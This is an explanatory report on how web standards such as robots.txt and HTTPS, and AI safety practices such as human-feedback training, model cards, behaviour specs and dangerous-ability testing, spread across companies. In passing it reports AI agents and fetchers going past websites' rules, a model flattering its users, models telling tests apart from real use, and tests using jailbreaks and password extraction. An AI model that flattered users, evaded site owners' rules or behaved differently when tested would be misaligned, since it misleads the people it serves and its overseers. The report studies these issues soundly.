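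Fetchers, programs that collect a page when a user asks a chatbot about something, are less likely to obey robots.txt. Kim and colleagues recorded OpenAI's promise that its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, would respect the file, but by 2026 OpenAI's documentation said the rules "may not apply" because a person starts each request. Chen and colleagues tested fetchers between September and November 2026 on websites they controlled. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's never requested the file, and the researchers found no request for it that they could trace to xAI. xAI's fetcher also presented itself as an ordinary browser and typically sent six requests per question, from more than a thousand networks, so a site owner would struggle to recognise it. Because the test sites allowed every crawler, the study shows which companies check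 the rules but not how often they break them.

TollBit, a company that charges AI crawlers for access to websites, counts breaches of robots.txt, although it has a commercial interest in the problem. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, four times an earlier figure. Part of the rise may come from sites adding prohibitions, because a crawler can then break more rules without changing its behavior. PPC Land, using TollBit's data, reports that ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in their robots.txt files in the first half of 2026. TollBit counts every such request, even if the crawler's operator never promised to obey robots.txt.

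AI agents that read a site's rules do not always follow them either. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested six agents asked to collect data from websites. Four of them fetched robots.txt almost every time, but agents that checked the rules more often did not comply more often. On sites whose terms of service prohibited scraping, about 70% of the reasons the agents gave for going ahead were that robots.txt allowed it.

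Many site owners no longer rely on asking crawlers to stay away. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, advises them to block unwanted fetchers at the server, since most ignore robots.txt. This works only if the server can recognise the fetcher. In August 2025, the network company Cloudflare documented the AI search company Perplexity using undeclared identities to fetch pages from sites that had banned its named crawler.

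### The IETF's work on AI preferences

robots.txt tells a crawler which pages it may fetch, but has no standard way to express what the operator may do with them. The IETF set up a working group, AI Preferences, to write a shared vocabulary for such wishes and a method of attaching them to content. The group moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026, and its work was still unfinished in October 2026.

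The group found it much harder to agree on how finished models may use pages than on training. Open Future (2026), an organisation that has followed the talks, describes two positions on such use that proved irreconcilable. Some participants also feared that a site refusing AI training would disappear from search results, now that search runs on AI. IETF minutes show that by March 2026 the chairs had removed many of the disputed terms and were aiming for a minimum viable product. The following month, Keller and Thomson (2026) published a draft vocabulary with a warning that none of it reflected consensus.

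Nottingham, one of the chairs, had described the difficulty in general terms a year earlier in *Bridging the Gap Between Standards and Policy* (2025). He argues that consensus works when participants want roughly the same thing, but works badly for conflicts over values. He also warns against making a standard compulsory before voluntary use has shown that it works, because companies that expect to be bound by the text start fighting over it. His advice fits formats well, but with a signal like Do Not Track, waiting for voluntary adoption may mean waiting for companies to act against their own interests.

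Four large companies then went ahead without the group's approval. On 30 October 2026, Kelley, of Anthropic, proposed a single robots.txt entry that refuses AI training by every participating company. The draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, has no formal standing at the IETF. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the same day to honour the signal, and Anthropic had started to build support for it. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reported that none of the four had yet put it into effect. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google plans to follow early that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date.

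A joint promise makes restraint easier, since each company knows that three rivals have accepted the same limit. But the promise mainly covers training, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers already obeyed a complete ban in Kim and colleagues' test. It leaves out the fetchers that most often ignore robots.txt, and OpenAI calls the effort voluntary in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*.

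### Why the same route led to different results

JSON and robots.txt spread in much the same way. Each began as one programmer's proposal, was adopted because it was simple, and became an IETF standard years later. Standardising JSON after it was in use worked well because its users already wanted their programs to understand each other, and the standard helped them do so. RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, also made the rules clearer, but it gave nobody a new reason to follow them.

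Companies can follow a rule for a long time even when nobody enforces it. robots.txt worked tolerably for more than two decades, while search companies lost little by complying and needed the goodwill of site owners. Compliance began to decline, unevenly, when companies stood to gain by ignoring it. Well-known companies still mostly respect a complete ban on their training crawlers, where a breach would be easy to see and embarrassing. They have been less consistent when fetching pages for users, where obeying would make their products worse and they can argue that the rule was never meant to cover such requests.

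## Why do security measures spread more slowly than useful features?

Browsers fetch web pages using HTTP, a protocol that originally sent everything unencrypted, so anyone on the route could read or change a page. HTTPS encrypts the connection and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. The IETF published a specification for HTTPS in 2000, but fifteen years later most page loads still used plain HTTP. By contrast, the data format JSON had reached large web companies within about four years.

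JSON was immediately useful to whoever adopted it, but a site owner who adopts HTTPS is guarding against attacks that might never happen, and most of the people protected are the site's visitors.

### What successful protocols have in common

Thaler and Aboba (2008) compared eight cases for the Internet Architecture Board in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218). They count a protocol as successful if it does what its designers intended and is widely deployed.

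Two factors mattered most at the start. The protocol had to meet a real need, so that its benefits outweighed the expense and disruption of adopting it, preferably at every organisation that had to change something. Adoption can involve buying equipment, retraining staff, disturbing other systems and upsetting a business model. The protocol also had to be incrementally deployable, as JSON was. A protocol that a single team can install has a better chance than one that requires several organisations to cooperate. The hardest protocols to deploy require a flag day, when everybody switches at once, as ARPA's contractors did in 1983.

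Multicast is an example of costs and benefits falling on different organisations. It lets a broadcaster send a single stream, which routers copy on the way to each receiver. Application makers stood to gain most, but every router along the path had to support it. The companies that ran those routers often charged by the amount of data sent, so multicast threatened their income. It was never widely adopted between networks, and the industry mostly kept sending a separate copy to each receiver.

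When proposals are about equally useful and easy to deploy, the one with free code and a freely available specification is often the one adopted. IPX, a protocol from the software company Novell, was arguably better designed than the original IP, but IP had free code in Berkeley's version of Unix. Thaler and Aboba found that many successful protocols began outside any standards body, and that an open process for maintaining the specification became important only after people depended on the protocol.

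Thaler and Aboba also list three signs that a protocol has failed: mainstream products don't include it, they include it but nobody installs them or switches the feature on, or it is switched on but no application relies on it. Every new protocol shows all three signs, so they suggest waiting five to ten years before judging one. They regard the signs as symptoms of an underlying problem, which is usually that somebody whose help the protocol needs has no reason to give it.

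Good security had little effect on whether a protocol was widely adopted. The early web spread even though it had no way to protect a credit card number and sent passwords in readable form. Attackers tend to ignore a protocol until it has many users, so designers can neglect security at first without consequences. By the time the attacks come, many people use the insecure version and would have to replace it.

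Some security measures spread quickly. Secure Shell (SSH), which encrypts the connection when someone logs in to a distant computer, largely replaced an older unencrypted tool called telnet. *Lessons from the Success of SSH* (Rosasco and Larochelle) attributes this to SSH being easy to use and able to do everything telnet could. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) adds that people mostly used SSH to reach their own organisation's computers. A system administrator who feared stolen passwords could order the switch, and the organisation got nearly all the benefit at once, even if no other organisation switched. This suggests that security measures spread slowly mainly when the benefit goes to outsiders or depends on what outsiders do.

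### Replacing something people already use

Nine years after RFC 5218, the Internet Architecture Board published RFC 8170, *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017). It distinguishes a flag day, when everyone switches at once, from coexistence, in which the old and new versions run side by side until the old one can be retired. A flag day is impractical once many organisations are involved. Coexistence requires maintaining two systems, and the old one may keep spreading in the meantime. With security measures, coexistence also lets an attacker choose the weaker version or trick two computers into using it.

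Thaler recommends that a transition plan start with what people have already installed, including versions that depart from the specification. The plan should explain what each organisation stands to gain or lose. He warns that planners easily fall into wishful thinking about other people's incentives. The plan should also define the phases, the conditions for moving from one to the next and a way to measure progress. Planners also need a fallback in case something breaks and a way to reach people who have never heard of the IETF.

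On World IPv6 Day, participants agreed to switch on IP version 6 with a fallback, which was to return to their old settings at the end of the day. Some found no problems and left it on. Competitors also feared that whoever moved first would lose customers if the change broke something, so the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, persuaded them to move at about the same time in a later event, World IPv6 Launch.

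### How HTTPS became normal

To use HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. In 2006 a certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, so it became common among shops and banks, but few other sites adopted it. Ozment and Schechter reported that fewer than 300,000 certificates existed, while .com alone had 40 million domain names.

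Measures that prove identity protect users less while many sites have yet to adopt them. A browser that received an unencrypted page could not tell whether the site had never adopted HTTPS or an attacker had interfered with the connection. Refusing all such pages would have cut the user off from most of the web, so browsers accepted them. This left visitors partly exposed even on sites that had paid for certificates.

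*Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2015 the five largest authorities still charged an average of $178 a year for a single-site certificate and $766 for one that also covered the site's subdomains. An administrator also had to generate a key, prove control of the site, wait for the certificate and install it, which could take over an hour even if the authority issued it immediately. The certificate expired after about a year, and the administrator had to repeat the process. About 20% of certificates lapsed before anyone renewed them, and a 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured.

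Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in December 2015, is a certificate authority that charges nothing and automates all of this. Software on the site's server requests a certificate and proves that it controls the site by completing a challenge, such as putting a particular file at a particular address. Let's Encrypt checks the result and issues the certificate, which the software can install and later renew without help. The certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage site owners to automate renewal.

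Around 200 hosting companies built Let's Encrypt into their services. Some of the largest then turned on HTTPS for every site they hosted, without asking the owners to do anything. By 2019, these companies' servers held more than half of the publicly accessible Let's Encrypt certificates, so the decisions of a few hundred businesses had brought HTTPS to a large part of the web.

Estimates of how far HTTPS has spread depend on the browser. The Chrome figures below come from Aas and colleagues for 2019 and from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) for other years. The Firefox figures come from Willison (2025), a software developer, for 2016 and from ISRG (2025), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, for later years.

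| Share of page loads over HTTPS | Chrome, by operating system | Firefox, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| **2015** | 30–45% | – |
| **Start of 2016** | – | 39% |
| **2019** | 72–95% | – |
| **About 2020** | 95–99% | About 80% |
| **2025** | Little changed | About 80% |

Some of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as those of office networks and home routers, where trusted certificates are hard to get. In 2025, Chrome on Linux, which the last two Chrome figures exclude, used HTTPS for 84% of all page loads but for nearly 97% of those from public sites.

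Browser makers pressured the sites that had not switched to HTTPS. From 2018 Chrome marked all HTTP pages "Not Secure". *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) calls this the strongest warning a browser could give at the time without spoiling the web for its users. But people overlooked it, and it appeared only after the connection had exposed their data. In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission before it opens a public site over HTTP.

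Google could do this because few such sites were left. In a trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week. Ten years earlier, the same setting would have interrupted people constantly, and many would have switched it off or changed browser. Each site that adopted HTTPS therefore made it easier for browser makers to be strict with the rest, which is an unusual network effect. Thompson and colleagues also contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic. For many, switching to HTTPS was not especially hard, but nobody had paid it any attention.

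A default can be almost as binding as a legal order. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, gives websites until 15 March 2027 to replace certificates that depend on one type of authority key, ECDSA P-256. After that, Chrome will show a full-page warning to anyone who visits an affected site. Google has no legal power over these sites, but few owners can ignore a warning that turns their visitors away.

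The US government ordered all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. Bucknall and colleagues credit this order, Let's Encrypt and browser warnings with finally making HTTPS widespread. The order's direct effect must have been small, because federal sites are a tiny part of the web. It may also have led agencies to routinely ask their suppliers for HTTPS, though this is a guess.

Let's Encrypt's contribution is also less clear than the timing suggests. HTTPS page loads roughly doubled in the four years after Let's Encrypt launched, and by January 2019 it had issued most of the certificates then valid. But page loads are concentrated on large sites, which could always afford certificates and mostly bought them elsewhere. Aas and colleagues found that Let's Encrypt certificates protected only 3.6% of new secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version. Free certificates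 brought in millions of small sites, while the large sites probably adopted HTTPS for other reasons, such as pressure from browsers and worry about surveillance. Aas (2025), writing as the head of ISRG, says in *A Note from our Executive Director* that the organisation can't claim all the credit.

### Measures that still lag

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. DNSSEC signs DNS answers so that software can detect forged ones. Its current specifications date from 2005, but Bucknall and colleagues report that adoption was still below 10% in October 2026. NLnet, a foundation that funds open internet software, put adoption at about 6% among the million most popular domains in June 2022.

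After signing a domain's records, the operator has to pass a key to the registry above the domain, often by hand. NLnet attributes the low rate largely to this step, which the IETF has since published a way to automate. The operator also benefits only if visitors' software checks the signatures, and the people who write that software have little reason to add checks until more domains are signed. Lian, Rescorla and colleagues (2013) point out in *Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment* that signing can also shut out some visitors, whose software handles DNSSEC badly and cannot connect to a signed domain. HTTPS has probably reduced demand for DNSSEC too, because a forged address usually leads to a server without the right certificate, and the browser then shows a warning.

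Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) protects the routes between networks. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can deliver to, and for most of the internet's history the neighbours accepted these announcements without checking them. With RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce them, and other networks can reject announcements that don't match. RPKI reached 50% coverage only recently. A record protects a network only to the extent that other networks check it, so RPKI faces much the same difficulty as DNSSEC. Far fewer organisations run networks than own domains, which may have made agreement on RPKI easier, although the RPKI and DNSSEC rates measure different things.

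IP version 6, though not mainly a security measure, has spread slowly for similar reasons and now reaches about half of users. It does not work directly with the old version, so early adopters had to run both and could still reach hardly anyone new. Meanwhile, devices called network address translators let many computers share one old-style address. Thaler and Aboba treat them as a model of incremental deployability, because they eased the address shortage for whoever installed them and needed no cooperation from anyone else. They also made version 6, which everyone had to adopt together, much less urgent.

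### A simple model of adoption

Ozment and Schechter call the common difficulty a bootstrapping problem: nobody adopts a measure, although a group of users would gain if they all did. Their model compares each user's benefit, which grows as others adopt, with the user's cost. In a simplified version, a firm adopts when

b + s·f > c

Here b is the private benefit the firm gets even if nobody else adopts, c is its cost of adopting, f is the share of firms that have already adopted, and s is the strength of the network effect. The same calculation applies whether the firm runs a website or trains AI models.

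As an illustration, suppose five firms have costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and s is 10. Each row of the table shows a firm's benefit once all the firms with lower costs have adopted.

| Firm's cost (c) | Share already adopted (f) | Benefit if b = 2 | Benefit if b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 8 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |

With b = 2, the first firm adopts because its benefit of 2 exceeds its cost of 1. That raises f to 0.2, so the next firm gets a benefit of 4 for a cost of 3 and adopts as well. The other three follow in turn. With b = 0, the first firm would get no benefit for its cost of 1, so it waits, and none of the others has a reason to adopt first.

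As a group, the firms lose a lot by waiting. If all five adopted, each would get a benefit of 8 from the other four, even with b = 0. Their benefits would total 40 and their costs 25, but the firm with a cost of 9 would be worse off by 1. Ozment and Schechter note that the winners could in principle compensate such losers, but this is difficult when the gains are spread thinly over many users. Somebody could instead order everyone to adopt, but would then have to cover the losers' costs or face their resistance.

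The three things that helped HTTPS spread each change a different term. Free tools such as Let's Encrypt lower c. A changed default, such as a browser warning, raises b, because a site that adopts HTTPS keeps visitors it would otherwise lose. The hosting companies' defaults lowered c instead, because site owners didn't have to do anything. A mandate that covers some firms raises f for all the others.

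In the example, a default that raised b from 0 to 2 would be enough by itself to get all five firms to adopt. A free tool or a partial mandate would not be. If the tool halves every cost but b is still 0, the first firm would face a cost of 0.5 for no benefit, so no firm adopts. If a regulator orders only the firm with the lowest cost to adopt, without lowering costs, the next firm would get a benefit of 2 at a cost of 3, so adoption stops there. With both the tool and the mandate, the second firm gets 2 at a cost of 1.5. The remaining firms then get 4 for 2.5, 6 for 3.5 and 8 for 4.5, so all five adopt.

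In broad outline, the card companies' rule brought merchants and banks to HTTPS, but most other sites did not follow while certificates were expensive and troublesome. Small sites adopted it in large numbers after Let's Encrypt removed most of the expense and trouble.

Ozment and Schechter discuss other ways to start adoption. Designers can bundle a security measure with something early adopters want anyway, which raises b. They can also aim it at large organisations that would benefit from using it internally, just as companies bought the first fax machines to connect their own offices. Or a group of likely adopters can agree to start using it at the same time, which gives each a higher f from the start.

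The model assumes that firms consider only the benefit they would get today. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner instead assumed that firms anticipate one another's choices. In their model, similar firms that know each other's interests always switch to a better standard, even from a well-established one. They get stuck with the old one only when they are unsure what the others want. If their assumption is closer to the truth, a believable joint announcement may achieve as much as a subsidy. World IPv6 Launch fits this view, because the participants had mainly been afraid of moving alone.

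The five-firm example also makes adoption look more all-or-nothing than it is. With these costs, every firm adopts if b is above 1, and none does if b is below 1. Real costs and benefits are less evenly spaced, so adoption can stall partway, as HTTPS did among merchants and banks.

The terms are also hard to estimate. In 2006 Ozment and Schechter expected DNSSEC to spread widely among those who would benefit from it, because the US government was funding free software and preparing a mandate for its own agencies, and because other security tools would make DNSSEC more useful. They were unsure how quickly these efforts would work. Twenty years later, adoption is still below 10%. DNSSEC may have remained too expensive or difficult to adopt despite the help, or most domain owners may never have had much to gain from it.

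## Which AI safety practices have spread by copying?

AI developers adopted several safety practices before any law required them, usually after one company had done so first. Four have spread furthest: training models on human feedback, publishing a model card for each model, publishing a document on how models should behave, and reporting tests for dangerous abilities at release. They differ mainly in how much a company gains by adopting them when others don't.

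### Training on human feedback

Writing a formula for a good answer is hard, but people can usually say which of two answers is better. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described a training method based on such comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People compared pairs of short clips of a simulated robot, and a model learned to predict which clip they would prefer. The researchers then used the model to score the robot's behavior and trained the robot to score well. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. The researchers saw this as safety research because a system with a badly written goal can score well while doing something nobody wanted.

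OpenAI later used the method for language models. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. This result gave companies a commercial reason to copy the method. Anthropic and DeepMind published their own versions in April and September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT, also trained on human feedback, that November, and Meta used the method for Llama 2 in 2023.

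The papers contained enough detail for others to repeat the work, and some of their authors changed employers. Two of the 2017 paper's co-authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, helped found Anthropic in 2021. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI the same year and to Anthropic in 2024. Later improvements have spread in much the same way. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source projects that release data, code and training recipes, and notes that developers of open and closed models often adopt each other's techniques.

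Adoption is deep because the method shapes the models people use, but that doesn't show how much safer it makes them. The method pushes a model towards whatever the raters prefer, and Bengio and colleagues warn that human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users, partly because the company had trained it on their thumbs-up ratings. A company can also copy the method in full and use it mostly to make its product more pleasant.

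### Model cards and system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). The card would describe, in a page or two, what a model is for, how well it works for different groups of people and where it fails. Google and OpenAI both published cards that year. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, made the card the first thing a visitor sees on a model's page, and Mitchell later joined the company.

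*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then searched the cards for the sections that Hugging Face's guidelines recommend.

| Section | Share of all cards that include it | Share of the top 100 cards |
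|---|---|---|
| **Training** | 74.3% | 81% |
| **Limitations** | 17.4% | 39% |
| **Evaluation** | 15.4% | 47% |
| **Citation** | 14.4% | 67% |
| **Environmental impact** | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had made the model but not how well it worked or where it failed. Over time, the share of cards with a training section rose, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections fell. Many of these models were probably small experiments whose makers expected few users, so the top 100 are a fairer test, but more than half of those also had no evaluation section.

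Two model-building tools automatically generated almost 85% of the environmental sections, so very few developers had copied that part of the card by hand.

A good model card takes little time to write and may attract users. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Liang and colleagues compared these models with 92 similar ones and found a moderate rise in weekly downloads. The benefit seems to have been too small, or too little known, to persuade most developers to write good cards.

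*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 Hugging Face cards three years later. Over 90% covered evaluation metrics, but only about a fifth included anything about interpretability, meaning how the model reaches its results. The samples and categories differ too much to show a trend. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 programmers who build on other people's models and surveyed 86. They found that poor documentation was one of the obstacles to handling safety properly.

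Frontier developers turned the card into a much longer document. In March 2023, OpenAI published a 60-page system card with GPT-4 that described the tests it had run and the safeguards it had added. Anthropic published a model card with Claude 2 that July, and by May 2025 its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was about 120 pages long.

Once readers expected a card, the press began to report when one was missing. Google drew criticism in spring 2025 for publishing its Gemini 2.5 Pro card about three weeks after people could use the model, and OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 without one. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July without a card, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic complained publicly, and xAI published one in August. Such public comparison pushes companies to publish a card but has much less influence on what the card contains.

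### Did companies become more open?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have run since 2023, is the broadest measure of what companies disclose. A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many uses. The index gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators it meets, such as disclosing the size of its training data.

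| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2023** | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| **May 2024** | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that all the companies submitted |
| **December 2025** | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, public documents for six |

Transparency therefore appears to have risen sharply and then fallen most of the way back, but changes in method account for part of both the rise and the fall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) attributes much of the early rise to asking companies to submit reports, which prompted them to disclose things they had never published. In 2025 the researchers made several indicators stricter, added new ones and scored four companies for the first time. Two of those companies, xAI and Midjourney, came last with 14 points each.

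But some of the fall is real. Seven of the nine companies scored in both of the last two editions lost points. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between two and six, which stricter indicators might explain. But OpenAI lost 14, Mistral lost 37, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta dropped from 60 to 31. A few companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies cooperated less with the researchers, too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

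The index scores may also reflect companies watching one another. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and all five scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, imitation raises companies that lag behind to an ordinary level but no further. However, the five are similar businesses and might have scored similarly without watching one another.

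Customers may influence developers' openness more than rivals do. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which often have to account for the software they buy. Amazon, which the researchers put in the same group, scored only in the middle, so having business customers does not guarantee openness.

### Documents on how a model should behave

In December 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which describes a way to train a model with a written list of principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers using a principle from the list. A model then chooses which of two answers fits the principles better, which replaces part of the human raters' work. In May 2023 Anthropic published the list it used for Claude, which it called a constitution. Anthropic had copied some of the principles from rules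 that DeepMind, a competitor, wrote for its experimental chatbot Sparrow.

OpenAI published its Model Spec a year later. It sets out whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a business customer and a user want different things, and how the model should handle difficult requests. OpenAI put the text in the public domain in February 2025, so anyone can reuse it. In January 2026, Anthropic also put a new constitution in the public domain, with much more of its length devoted to giving reasons.

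Microsoft followed in September 2026 with a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules.

The three companies have copied the idea of such a document more than its contents. The idea is useful because staff need a common standard for judging answers and business customers want to know what a model will refuse to do. Each company's reasons for publishing are less clear, and none of these documents is good evidence of them.

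Adoption is deepest at Anthropic and OpenAI, which use their documents in training. Microsoft had not yet done so when it published its draft, but it plans to use a revised version from 2027. Training a model on such a document does not settle how it behaves. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues tested twelve leading models on prompts that force a choice between two worthwhile aims. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them. OpenAI's models broke the Model Spec far more often on those prompts than on others, in many cases because the text was ambiguous or contradicted itself.

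### Reports on dangerous abilities

The GPT-4 system card also set an example for reporting dangerous abilities. Before the release, OpenAI let a non-profit group, now called METR, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The group found the model could not do so effectively, and OpenAI published the result. Anthropic had also given the group access to Claude.

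Two months later, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and non-profits jointly argued for such tests in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane and colleagues, 2023). Google DeepMind published results for its Gemini models in March 2024, and in July Meta reported on whether Llama 3 helped people plan chemical or biological attacks. The practice seems to have spread through a small network of researchers who wrote papers together and read each other's results. Customers seem to have done less to spread it than they did to spread human feedback. The practice has not reached every developer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 without reporting tests of this kind.

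Test results affect decisions at the leading companies. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with stronger safeguards because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Acting on test results is deeper adoption than only publishing them, though the companies still released the models after adding protections.

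Outsiders have trouble checking the reports. Wan and colleagues found that companies tested their main models extensively but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model that has seen the questions may look more capable than it is. Tests can also understate a model's abilities, which is more worrying for safety. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a company could miss a dangerous ability before release.

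More outside testing would help, but it is much less useful to everyone else if the developer can keep the results quiet. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding outside testing, amid doubts about the science and the testers' independence. Two weeks later, Stan (2026) relayed a report in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies had sought significant control over what the testers could publish, because they were worried about trade secrets.

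Copying explains the early reports better than the recent ones. The government had some influence even early on, since seven companies promised the White House in July 2023 to publish safety reports on important new models. Europe's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, the month xAI published its Grok 4 card. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A company's first report after those dates is weak evidence of copying, because the rules may have prompted it.

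### Testing a competitor's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, including o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

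In one set of tests, testers hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. The Claude models did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. On questions that invite invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. OpenAI cautioned against treating this as a contest, partly because its staff had developed some of the prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models.

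Anthropic's tests covered situations that OpenAI had not focused on, such as whistleblowing, and pointed to weaknesses such as cooperation with harmful requests. OpenAI found the exercise fairly straightforward and thought more standardised testing software would make it easier.

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to testing each other's models again. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* described negotiations in 2026. A Chinese summary of the story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, lists the proposed terms: a legally binding agreement, access to models already on sale but not unreleased ones, and a promise by each company not to keep the other's data. Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026) relays a podcast's account that the companies then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

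Ehsan, who writes for investors, offers some plausible reasons. A company that lets a rival look for weaknesses gives away commercially useful information immediately, while everyone shares the safety benefit. The rival could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. And if a company releases a model after a rival has warned it of a fault, the warning may later be used as evidence in court. These drawbacks would have been smaller in 2025, when the exercise was a pilot without a binding contract, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they were the deciding reasons.

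Elon Musk proposed in September 2026 that the main American and Chinese AI companies test each other's models before release, according to StartupCafe's *Elon Musk cere ca OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta şi marile companii chineze* (2026). That would go further than the abandoned deal, under which companies would have found faults only after release.

### Disclosures that few companies copied

Other ideas did not catch on, such as the datasheets for datasets that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. These would record where training data came from, how people had collected it and what it should not be used for. The proposal came a few months before the one for model cards, which Gebru also worked on. Yet Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. A datasheet can help a company that sues over copyright or a competitor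 that wants to build a similar model, so developers have reasons to withhold one that do not apply to a list of intended uses.

Few companies have copied the most open one either. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 index and disclosed six items that no other company did. IBM's competitors could read its disclosures, but most scored less than half as high.

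## Which AI safety practices have spread through shared tools?

A company that copies a safety practice from a rival's paper still has to build the software for it. A shared tool provides most of that software, along with defaults such as the instructions it gives a model and the way it scores answers. Organisations that use the same tool with the same settings can compare their results.

Seemingly minor differences between evaluation tools can substantially change a model's score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's LLaMA 65B model scored 63.7 on a well-known multiple-choice test in one evaluation program and 48.8 in another.

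### Software for running tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released its evaluation software, Inspect, as open source in May 2024. An evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a model to test. If the tasks take several steps, Inspect can run the model as an agent that uses tools such as a web browser. The agent can work in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. A scorer then marks the results, sometimes by using another model to grade them, and Inspect keeps a log of the run.

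The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The evaluations' maintainers write on Manifund, a site where projects seek funding, that evaluators would otherwise have to use unmaintained research code.

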